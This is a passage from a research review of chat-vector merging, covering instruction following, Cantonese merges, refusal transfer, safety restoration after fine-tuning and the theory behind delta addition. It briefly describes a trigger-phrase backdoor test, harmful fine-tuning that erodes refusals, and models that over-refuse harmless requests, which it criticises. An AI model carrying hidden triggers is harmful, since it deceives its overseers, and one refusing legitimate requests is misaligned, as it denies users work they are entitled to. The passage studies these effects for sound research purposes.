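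The clearest results come from IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. The original chat model met every requirement in 35.3% of the prompts. After further training on 100 million tokens of news, it scored 29.2%, and after 1 billion it scored 22.6%. The base model trained on 1 billion tokens of the same news scored 9.8%, and adding the residual raised this to 37.5%. The 2.2-point lead over the original chat model could be due to chance, but the 15-point lead over the chat model trained on the same 1 billion tokens is too large for that.

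The results on GSM8K are more mixed. With a lenient count of correct answers, the model with the residual scored 73.2% after 1 billion tokens, close to the original chat model's 75.1%. With a strict count, it scored 49.5%, compared with 75.0% for the original chat model and 55.4% for the chat model trained on the news. The strict count normally requires the answer to follow a set format, shown in five worked examples. The model with the residual apparently still solved most of the problems but often presented the answer differently, even though the method is meant to restore instruction following.

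None of the benchmarks test knowledge of the news, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned anything useful from it or kept what it learned after the addition. Jindal and colleagues also added the residual to a derivative of Llama 3 8B that Cerebras, an AI hardware company, had fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. This raised its IFEval score from 20.9% to 32.9%. They report less consistent results for models of around 1.5 billion weights, in experiments that also moved residuals between model versions. A later workshop version, *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, presents the same method for Llama and Qwen models trained on up to 1 billion tokens of new text.

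### Combining two half-strength deltas

Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, did test the new knowledge. They trained base models on news articles from 2020 using DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and then asked questions that the articles answer. Their formula scales both deltas:

θ(new) = θ(base) + α·δ(news) + β·δ(chat)

They found that α = β = 0.5 worked reliably across models. The alternative was to train the chat model directly on the articles. This table gives the share of answers that contained the exact reference answer, for questions about the news and for unrelated questions from a dataset called Natural Questions:

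| Model and questions | Chat model | Chat model trained on news | Both deltas at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, news | 19% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B, unrelated | 34% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemma 7B, news | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma 7B, unrelated | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B, news | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B, unrelated | 22% | 13% | 23% |

Adding the deltas gave the models at least as much knowledge of the news as training the chat model directly, and it did not reduce their performance on unrelated questions. After direct training, the Llama 3 and Mistral chat models gave about a third fewer correct answers to those questions.

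Some of the benefit may come from weakening the chat delta, regardless of what else is added. Fleshman and Van Durme scaled down Llama 3's chat delta without training on any new text, and the model did better on Natural Questions. They conclude that instruction tuning probably obscures some of the knowledge from pretraining.

Their tests with retrieval raise the same doubt. In one, they gave the models the passage that contained the answer, and the combined Llama 3 model still beat the ordinary chat model, 64% to 58%. The researchers suggest that knowing the subject helps a model interpret the passage. A half-strength chat model may also just be better at this kind of question. Comparing the combined model with a half-strength model that hadn't seen the news would help to separate the two explanations.

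Adding the chat delta at half strength worked for Fleshman and Van Durme, although it ruined Chinese-LLaMA's answers. They tested only question answering, and answering a factual question takes much less of what a chat model learns than writing a good reply to an open-ended request. They also tested a compressed version of the delta, which kept only the strongest directions of each matrix, enough to make up half of its squared size. For Llama 3, this took 19.2% of the original number of parameters and gave nearly the same results, with 26% on the news questions and 34% on the unrelated ones. A test of conversation might have shown a larger loss, because when Liu and colleagues truncated Llama 2 Chat's delta, conversation suffered much more than performance on TruthfulQA.

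### Cantonese and a reasoning model

Newer chat models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chat vector can transfer this behavior too. Written Cantonese is scarce because its roughly 85 million speakers mostly write in a form of Chinese closer to Mandarin. The researchers further pretrained two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens related to Cantonese or Hong Kong, about a fifth of which were English text meant to limit forgetting.

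The two models were 8B and 30B-A3B. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router in each layer sends every token to a few of the layer's 128 "experts", so each token uses only about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion weights. The vector for the 8B model came from the official Qwen3 8B, which can answer with or without reasoning first, and the vector for the larger model came from Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking 2507, which always reasons. The researchers kept the original vocabulary, so all the matrices matched.

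They describe the pretraining as a light modification, which should suit the merge. Their evidence is that the overall size of the weights fell by just 0.085% in the 8B model and 0.044% in the larger one, but this doesn't measure how far the weights moved. A delta 4% the size of the weights and at right angles to them would change their overall size by only 0.08%.

Cheng and colleagues tested the merged models on HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice benchmarks. It includes MMLU in English and Cantonese, and questions on Hong Kong culture, the Cantonese language, and academic and professional subjects.

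| Category | Qwen3 8B | Merged 8B | Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking | Merged 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English | 81.08 | 80.04 | 86.65 | 80.71 |
| MMLU, Cantonese | 76.68 | 76.96 | 82.52 | 80.26 |
| Culture | 57.94 | 66.67 | 68.65 | 70.24 |
| Language | 39.50 | 41.50 | 57.00 | 55.00 |
| Academic and professional | 81.61 | 82.36 | 86.70 | 85.59 |
| Average | 67.36 | 69.51 | 76.30 | 74.36 |

The paper lists the changes in the average as +3.18% and −2.55%. These percentages are relative to the donor's score, and the changes are +2.15 and −1.94 in percentage points.

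About four fifths of the 8B model's gain comes from the culture questions. The base model scored 66.27 on these after the Hong Kong pretraining and the merged model scored 66.67, so the merged model seems to have kept what the base model learned. This is stronger evidence than the news experiment provided that new knowledge can survive adding the chat vector.

The larger model's score fell most on the English MMLU, by almost 6 points. The model had trouble ending about 4% of its answers there, but getting all of those wrong would lower the score by about 3.5 points, assuming it would otherwise have answered them as accurately as its donor. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that after the merge the router may send English tokens to experts that adapted to Chinese text. The two models also differ in size, pretraining learning rate and kind of donor, so we can't attribute the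 drop to the mixture-of-experts design.

Multiple-choice scores don't show what language a model reasons in, so the researchers also gave the models eight prompts, with a system prompt asking for Hong Kong Cantonese. On a maths problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, both official models and both merged ones correctly answered 18 dollars. But the merged 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as its donor did, even though Hong Kong uses Traditional characters and the training data was largely in them. Simplified characters appeared in its reasoning for seven of the eight prompts.

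On the duck-egg problem, the official 30B-A3B model reasoned in Cantonese, while the merged version began in Cantonese and later shifted towards formal written Chinese. Over all eight prompts, both models reasoned mostly in written Chinese, and the merged one wrote about 38% more. The Chinese-LLaMA problem has partly moved from the answer into the reasoning, so testing only the answers would miss it.

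The vector also can't supply an ability that the donor lacks. The official Qwen3 models could not translate between written Chinese and Cantonese, and neither could the merged ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore went on to train the merged models on 74,865 examples, partly to teach them translation and partly to get them to reason in Cantonese. They followed this with DPO and RL:

| Stage | 8B average | 30B-A3B average |
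|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After SFT | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 62.80 | 73.16 |

SFT seriously damaged both models. A quarter of the 8B model's training examples contained no reasoning, and the model learned to skip reasoning in about 65% of its responses to the training prompts. The larger model got stuck in loops, and a quarter of its benchmark answers reached the length limit. Some of the later losses came from formatting, because the benchmark expects only a letter as the answer. The larger merged model answered with only a letter 99% of the time, but did so only 10% of the time after DPO.

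After nearly 2,000 GPU-hours of this training, both models reason and answer in Cantonese, but neither has regained the score of the merged model, which needed no training beyond the pretraining. Fine-tuning and the vector worked well together in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but they added the vector after fine-tuning, whereas Cheng and colleagues added it before. The data and models differ too much to say that the order explains the different results, although in the experiments that trained Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3's chat model further, later training also weakened instruction following.

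### Released models and attempts to avoid the trade-off

Several models built this way are publicly available. Cheng and colleagues released both merged models and the two final ones. Sarasua and colleagues released models for Basque, Welsh and Swahili. The Basque ones include *Llama-eus-8B-DIPLomA* and *Llama-eus-1B-DIPLomA*, which takes its delta from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

In *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues try to avoid the conflict between the donor's habits and the new language. They argue that simple merging forces a choice, because measures that protect the model's original abilities also weaken the new language. Before the further pretraining, they copy an ordinary model's layers into a mixture-of-experts model, with different experts for different languages. They then expand the chat delta to the same shape and add it. They report better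 results in the new languages than alternatives of similar size or training compute achieve, with the original abilities largely intact.

In *InstructionCP*, Chen, Hwang and Lee continue pretraining a chat model instead of adding a chat vector. They wrap the new-language text in the markers that the model uses to separate the user's turns from its own, and report that the model learns the language and can still hold a conversation.

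## Do refusals transfer with the chat vector?

Refusals mostly transfer with the chat vector. Adding Llama 2's vector to a Chinese model made its answers much safer, even in a set-up where the model answered every prompt in Chinese. We are less certain how well refusals transfer to a new language, because several models with the vector often answered in English. We also don't know how often these models refuse harmless requests.

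### Unsafe answers to Chinese prompts

Huang and colleagues took 200 prompts from each of seven scenarios in Safety Prompts, a Chinese benchmark. They gave GPT-3.5 each prompt and answer and asked whether the answer was safe, explaining that the model should reject or disapprove of unsafe requests. These are the shares of unsafe answers from their own Traditional Chinese version of Llama 2 13B:

| Scenario | Fine-tuning | Vector | Fine-tuning, then vector | Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese training |
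|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| Crimes | 37.5% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Discrimination | 24.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| Privacy and property | 15.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Ethics | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Physical harm | 1.5% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Mental health | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The vector helped a lot in the first four scenarios. In the other three, the fine-tuned model rarely gave unsafe answers, so there was little to improve. On physical harm, the model with only the vector gave 11 unsafe answers compared with 3, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

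Across all seven scenarios, 7.9% of the answers in the last column were unsafe, compared with 3.4% for the model that had the vector added last. Further training seems to weaken refusals, much as it weakens instruction following.

The table has no figures for the Chinese model before fine-tuning or adding the vector, but the toxicity test does. Huang and colleagues had models continue about 2,200 fragments of web text, translated into Chinese, and scored the output with Perspective API, a tool that rates offensive language. With further pretraining alone, the model wrote toxic text for 8% of the fragments, compared with 4% after fine-tuning and 1% with the vector. (The paper prints these figures as 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 under a percent sign, but 0.08% would be fewer than two fragments.) On the English originals, the vector cut the toxic share from 15% to 2%. This test measures offensive language,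 so a model can do well on it without refusing anything.

The vector gave weaker protection when prompts used role play to draw out unsafe answers. On 1,000 such prompts, 46.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were unsafe, compared with 32.1% for the model with both fine-tuning and the vector, and 23.0% for the model with only the vector. Fine-tuning may have made the model with both more likely to take on the roles, but Huang and colleagues didn't investigate this.

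### Refusals in English

Could the models have seemed safer only because they switched to English? Comparing the unsafe rates with the share of answers in Chinese helps to answer this:

| Model | Answers in Chinese | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, all seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own Chinese model, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 66.0% | 21.4% |
| Own Chinese model, vector | 62.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Own Chinese model, fine-tuned, then vector | 100% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
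| Chinese-LLaMA, vector | 20.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, half vector | 99.9% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 100% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned, then half vector | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

With the full vector, Chinese-LLaMA was almost always safe but answered only a fifth of the prompts in Chinese. With half the vector, it answered in Chinese, but nearly half of its answers to the insult prompts were unsafe. One explanation is that its refusals depended on switching to English, the main language of the model the vector came from. Another is that half the vector was too weak to produce refusals in any language, since it was also too weak for ordinary instructions. Halving the vector changed both its strength and the language of the answers, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

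If the language check covered the same 1,400 prompts, Chinese-LLaMA with the full vector gave about 290 answers in Chinese and only 10 unsafe answers in any language. Even if all 10 were in Chinese, about 97% of its Chinese answers were safe. But the model may have answered the harmless prompts in Chinese and switched to English when it refused. Separate unsafe rates for Chinese and English answers to clearly harmful prompts would help settle this.

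When Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to their own Chinese model and asked it where to get drugs, it refused in English. That protects the public as well as a refusal in Chinese would, but it is a poor answer for someone who can't read English. The same problem could affect a person asking about their mental health.

The best evidence that refusals transfer into Chinese comes from the researchers' own model, which combines fine-tuning with the chat vector. Its unsafe rate was 3.4%, compared with 21.4% for fine-tuning alone. It answered every safety prompt in Chinese, so a switch to English can't explain the improvement.

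The already fine-tuned version of Chinese-LLaMA gave 24 unsafe answers out of 1,400, which left much less room for improvement. Adding half the vector reduced these to 6 without affecting the language. That is probably a real improvement, but the low starting count also shows that a Chinese model can become fairly safe without the vector. The 66% unsafe rate for insults therefore reflects Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning data as much as fine-tuning in general.

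GPT-3.5 judged whether answers were safe, not whether the model refused, so a harmless reply that didn't address the question could also pass. But the paper's examples include refusals. When a user asked how to get a bank's new passwords, the two versions of the researchers' model that had the vector refused in Chinese, while the two without it suggested illicit methods.

*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) tested chat vectors for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. The models with the vector did better than the original chat models on two tests of hateful language, which measure whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to harmful ones. On TruthfulQA, the Llama model with the vector scored 11 points lower than the original.

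These tests don't involve refusing a request. The chat models also improved on the hate tests after further training in the new language without a vector, so the training itself may explain much of the gain.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

A chat model may refuse fewer harmful requests after developers fine-tune it for a new task, even if the data is harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions in three languages, on code and on maths. The original model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the 550 harmful questions in CatQA, their test set. The average rose to 33.6% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 22.2% after full fine-tuning.

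Their method, RESTA, adds a safety delta to the fine-tuned model. They describe the damage as a step backwards along that delta:

θ(tuned) = θ(chat) + δ(task) − λ·δ(safe)

Adding γ·δ(safe) then gives

θ(restored) = θ(chat) + δ(task) − (λ − γ)·δ(safe)

If γ equals λ, this cancels the damage completely. In practice, nobody knows λ, and fine-tuning may also weaken refusals in ways that the safety delta doesn't capture. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for all their models.

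They computed the safety delta by subtracting the weights of a less safe copy of the chat model from those of the original. They didn't use the chat vector because it combines safety with helpfulness. Their results therefore show that a delta can transfer refusals, but they aren't a direct test of the chat vector.

| Test and fine-tuning method | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | After adding the safety delta |
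|---|---|---|
| CatQA, LoRA | 33.6% | 13.2% |
| CatQA, full fine-tuning | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| Average of three other tests, LoRA | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| Average of three other tests, full fine-tuning | 9.2% | 1.6% |

The researchers used some CatQA questions to make the safety delta, so the other tests are fairer. Adding the safety delta reduced task scores by an average of 2.4% of their value with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. Using DARE to delete a random 30% of the task delta first made the LoRA models slightly safer still.

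The safety delta worked less well in Chinese and Vietnamese than in English. It reduced the average share of harmful answers to the Chinese version of CatQA from 55.1% to 37.8% after LoRA fine-tuning, and to the Vietnamese version from 45.5% to 24.1% after full fine-tuning. The original Llama 2 7B Chat also gave harmful answers more often in these languages than in English, at 15.3% in Chinese and 10.2% in Vietnamese. A chat vector from such a donor may therefore produce weaker refusals in Chinese than the donor gives in English.

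Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, found that RESTA can be much more costly. They fine-tuned newer chat models on data that included harmful examples, then compared RESTA with a method of their own. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned to sort texts by topic:

| Task and method | Task accuracy | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, fine-tuned only | 86% | 4% | 12% |
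| News, RESTA | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| News, LSSF | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Yahoo questions, fine-tuned only | 63% | 4% | 12% |
| Yahoo questions, RESTA | 25% | 33% | 62% |
| Yahoo questions, LSSF | 64% | 100% | 99% |

RESTA did much better on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. On the news task, it restored refusals to at least 92% on every safety test without reducing task accuracy. Adding a whole safety delta evidently reduces accuracy much more in some models than in others.

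LSSF adds only part of the safety delta. The researchers run 128 harmful prompts, paired with refusals, through the safe chat model and record the outputs of each weight matrix. They find the strongest directions in these outputs, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and keep only the part of the delta that writes to those directions. Leaving out some extra weighting, the formula for each matrix is

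W(restored) = W(tuned) + α·UUᵀ·ΔW(safe)

This works even though a chat model's full delta is usually far from low-rank. Some studies find that refusal behaviour depends on a small part of the weights.

In another experiment, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra safety training. Its refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its IFEval score for following checkable instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. Applying DARE to the safety delta raised that score only to 45.9, as expected, since DARE is meant to preserve a delta's effects, including unwanted ones. Adding only the selected directions to the original chat model gave the same refusal rate and an IFEval score of 81.9.

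Other researchers have tried alternatives to adding one fixed delta everywhere. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers. Because the amount of damage is unknown, *TRACE* (2026) repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains a safety patch to repair the damage. *HyperSafe* (2026) generates safety weights from the model's internal activity.

The right amount of correction may also depend on how people use the model. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trains a network to turn fine-tuned weights into safer ones, and blends a cautious version with a more aggressive one. According to the paper, scientific models need the cautious version to preserve their knowledge. SPECTRA, the method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), adds a refusal direction from the safe model directly to the weights, without further training.

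### Refusing too much

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful questions. The models above did not refuse everything, since Huang and colleagues' model with the vector could still answer ordinary Chinese questions and LSSF's models did their tasks. But these results don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

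Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the vector also makes a model refuse reasonable requests, and one of their examples suggests that they should have. When a user asked to learn some swear words, their Chinese model with the vector refused. The paper presents this as a success, but a language learner might have a good reason to ask. Bhardwaj and colleagues and Zhou, Qiu and colleagues likewise relied on harmful questions and ordinary tasks in their main experiments.

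The closest evidence comes from a different kind of merge. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) combined two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google. One had learned to classify how harmful a request is, and the other to refuse attempts to get around its safety training. All four merging methods preserved most of the refusals, at 81% to 85%, but the merged models classified at most 12.9% of requests correctly. The researchers call this a collapse into broad refusal.

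The two deltas were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so they didn't simply cancel. Choudhary and colleagues instead point to the refusal delta's larger size, which gave it more influence in the merge. A chat vector might have a similar effect if its refusals were stronger than the new model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers could test this by giving the donor and the merged model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in both languages.

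### Compression and safety

Compressing a delta can make a model safer or less safe, depending on what the delta contains. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, studied chat models that had become less safe through later fine-tuning. They left the original chat weights intact and compressed only the later delta with BitDelta, which keeps the signs and one scale per matrix. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5:

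| Model | Original chat model | After harmful fine-tuning | With that delta compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.10 | 3.34 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.01 | 3.69 | 1.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.20 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 1.88 | 1.95 | 1.92 |

Compression undid almost all of the damage to Llama 2 7B but little of the damage to Mistral. The fine-tuning had barely affected Qwen2 on these prompts, so there was little to undo. Compressing the whole fine-tuned model to eight bits per weight made almost no difference for any of the three models.

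Compression probably helps because it weakens whatever the later fine-tuning taught, harmful or not. In another test, the researchers taught Llama 2 7B Chat to begin its answer with a harmless marker sentence whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. It did so 95% of the time before compression and 9% afterwards. Compression also weakened useful training. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the same model's score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 48.2% to 63.9%, and compressing the resulting delta lowered it to 57.6%.

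The weight changes that produce refusals are part of the chat vector, so compressing the vector could weaken refusals. BitDelta preserved most of Llama 2 Chat's conversational ability, but a good conversation score doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses harmful requests. Developers who compress a chat vector before adding it should test refusals separately.

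## Why does the addition work, and when does it fail?

Adding a chat vector works if the weights it changes have roughly the same effects in the new model as in the base model the vector came from. Limited further training mostly preserves those effects. Heavy retraining can alter them, and a separately pretrained model never had them, so in either case adding the vector may do nothing or badly damage the model.

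### How two changes interact

Take a model with only two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b. Both weights start at 1. Chat tuning adds 0.1 to a, and continual pretraining adds 0.1 to b. With both changes, the output is

1.1 × 1.1 = 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01

The first 0.1 is the effect of chat tuning and the second is the effect of pretraining. The remaining 0.01 is the interaction, which neither change produces alone. It is a tenth of the chat effect, so the two effects nearly add up. Now suppose that pretraining adds 1 to b:

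1.1 × 2 = 1 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.1

The interaction is now as large as the chat effect, so the chat change has twice the effect it had in the original model. If pretraining had moved b to 0 instead, the chat change would have no effect, and with b at −1 it would reverse the original effect.

The interaction is the product of the two changes, but its size relative to the chat effect depends only on how far b moved, because halving the chat vector halves both the interaction and the chat effect. Even with a small chat vector, the interaction can therefore be large relative to the chat effect if the new base model has moved a long way.

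The same reasoning applies to a real model f with weights θ, chat delta δ and pretraining delta κ. If both deltas are small, the output is nearly linear in them:

f(θ + δ + κ) ≈ f(θ) + δ·∇f + κ·∇f

where ∇f holds the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The exact interaction is

f(θ + δ + κ) − f(θ + δ) − f(θ + κ) + f(θ)

Only this quantity has to be small. The output can curve sharply along δ alone without making the addition fail, because the chat model already includes that curvature.

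For two layers in a row, where chat tuning changes the second and pretraining changes the first, the product becomes

(W₂ + δ)(W₁ + κ) = W₂W₁ + δW₁ + W₂κ + δκ

If κ is 3% of the size of W₁, the interaction δκ will typically be about 3% of the chat effect δW₁. With 32 earlier layers, each changed by 3%, independent errors would grow to about 17% of the chat effect, while errors that all reinforced one another would grow larger than the chat effect itself. These estimates are rough, since real models add each layer's output to a running total, which dampens the growth of errors. But some further training changes weights by much more than 3%, as Code Llama's did.

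### What the theory explains

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether near-linearity really explains why task vectors add. They replaced the model with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

The functions of this form make up the model's tangent space, where the effects of different task vectors add exactly. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks. They then added all eight task vectors to the real model and to its linear approximation. These are the average accuracies:

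| CLIP model | Before | Vectors added to the real model | Vectors added to the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 65.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |

The linear part accounts for only 38% to 52% of the improvement, so near-linearity can't be the whole explanation. But linear models do combine tasks more cleanly. When the fine-tuning was also done inside the tangent space, the combined models outperformed the ordinary ones, scoring 76.5%, 81.3% and 88.5%.

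Their own explanation is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. The output can depend nonlinearly on the weights, as long as the vectors don't interfere with each other. For pairs of tasks, they measured how often adding the second vector changed a prediction on the first task. These changes were rare close to the pretrained weights and became more common when they scaled the vectors above their original strength. Pretrained networks showed weight disentanglement but randomly initialized ones didn't, so it seems to come from pretraining.

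The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that the tasks have separate inputs, such as photos of cars and photos of handwritten digits. A chat vector doesn't fit this assumption well, because a model answering a question in Chinese needs its Chinese training and its chat tuning to work on the same input. Weight disentanglement doesn't establish whether they will. The experiments also used image classifiers, and the theory doesn't specify a distance at which the addition should start to fail.

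Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, appeal to a different idea, linear mode connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them:

loss((1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂), for every t from 0 to 1

This also doesn't fully explain why adding a chat vector works. The base model, the chat model, the further pretrained model and the merged model form a parallelogram. The midpoint between the chat model and the further pretrained model is θ + ½δ + ½κ, the half-strength recipe that Fleshman and Van Durme used for news. The full merge, θ + δ + κ, is the corner opposite the base model, so it isn't on the line between those two models. Low loss along that line would be a good reason to try the half-strength mixture, but only indirect evidence that the full sum works.

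### From one Llama to the next

Lin and colleagues tested the addition on two successive releases from Meta, Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the chat vector from each release and added it to the base model of the other:

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 vector | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
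| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 vector | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

Both merged models follow instructions about as well as the official chat models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their scores track the chat model that supplied the vector. The older vector brings Llama 3.1 to 29.9, close to Llama 3.0 Instruct's 28.8, and the newer vector brings Llama 3.0 most of the way to Llama 3.1 Instruct's 50.3. The clearest shortfall is on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Llama 3.0 with the newer vector scores 25.9 and both official chat models score about 31.

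Deltas from longer tuning pipelines transferred just as well. Tulu 3 8B started from Llama 3.1 and went through SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards. Lin and colleagues added its complete delta to Llama 3.0. The resulting model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 85.1 on GSM8K, compared with 81.5 and 87.9 for Tulu 3 itself.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, made the same transfer from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and tested it on twelve benchmarks. Their headline result is that the merged 70B model reaches about 95% of the average performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Averaging their scores for all the models puts this in context:

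| Size | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 vector | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.9 | 59.9 | 66.3 |
| 70B | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

The old Llama 3 Instruct also reaches 95% at 70B. The vector evidently carried over nearly everything the old chat model could do, but the new base model added almost nothing to the average. The merged model also lacked what Meta's newer tuning had added. On API-Bank, a test of using software tools, the merged 8B model scored 51.9, compared with 48.9 for Llama 3 Instruct and 82.1 for Llama 3.1 Instruct.

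Cao and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores themselves add up, by predicting the merged model's score as

new base score + old chat score − old base score

They report that this explains over 99% of the variation in the real scores. This is weaker support for the linear argument than it sounds, because scores vary so much between benchmarks that even a mediocre prediction can do well by this measure. The formula gives 60.6 for the 70B model on API-Bank, where the real score was 82.9, and 58.5 for the 8B model on IFEval, where the real score was 72.3. In both cases, the old chat model's score was closer to the real one.

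Specialized deltas lose a little more performance when transferred. Cao and colleagues moved the delta of a medical model built on Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1. On six medical tests, the merged model averaged 89.8, compared with 93.0 for the original medical model and 77.5 for Llama 3 Instruct.

They also tried continual pretraining on a very small scale. They trained Llama 3.1 on a short made-up biography of a "Dr. Fantasy", using about half a million tokens in total if each GPU processed one sequence per step, and then added a chat delta. The merged models correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the biography, while the official chat models answered none correctly. General abilities mostly survived, although the merged 8B model scored 9 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct on HumanEval and 11 points below it on a function-calling test. The Chinese Llama 2 experiment used 3.1 billion tokens,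 so this much smaller test is weak evidence about heavy retraining.

### Checkpoints further apart

Neither group measured the distance between the two Llama base models. For a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. M1, M2 and M3 come from the main stage of pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. M4 and M5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, which used better web text and more science and maths. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added each delta to the other four. These are the GSM8K scores:

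| Delta added | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From M1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From M2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Between M4 and M5, the transferred delta works about as well as direct fine-tuning. From M2 to M3, it gives about two fifths of the improvement that direct fine-tuning does. Adding the delta from M1 or M2 to M5 lowers its score from 65.5 to below 20. On harder maths problems, the distant deltas do less damage, and they improve M4's score.

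Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models close together in a linearly connected region. They infer this from which transfers succeeded and don't report the loss along the lines between checkpoints. Distance and connectivity can't explain the whole table, because both are the same in either direction, yet M3's delta helps M4 while M4's delta doesn't help M3. M3 and M4 are 6,000 steps apart, as are M4 and M5.

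The researchers add that a target model has to be capable enough to use the delta. Another possible explanation is that M4 had already learned much of its maths from the second-stage text, so its fine-tuning delta contained less maths to transfer. Fine-tuning raised M4's score by 11 points and M3's by 36.

Instruction following may transfer better than maths. When Lin and colleagues added the full chat delta of the finished OLMo 2 model to M3, M3's IFEval score rose from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the official chat model's 75.6. Its GSM8K score rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, compared with 85.3 for the chat model. Adding the same delta to M0, a much earlier checkpoint, barely changed its IFEval score and lowered its MMLU score from 25.0, the level of guessing, to 1.4, presumably because the model stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read.

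A failed merge can still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the badly damaged combination of M5 and M1's delta on the same maths data, and it scored 78.6, slightly above the 75.5 from fine-tuning M5 directly. However, the merged model had the benefit of two rounds of training, one of them on M1.

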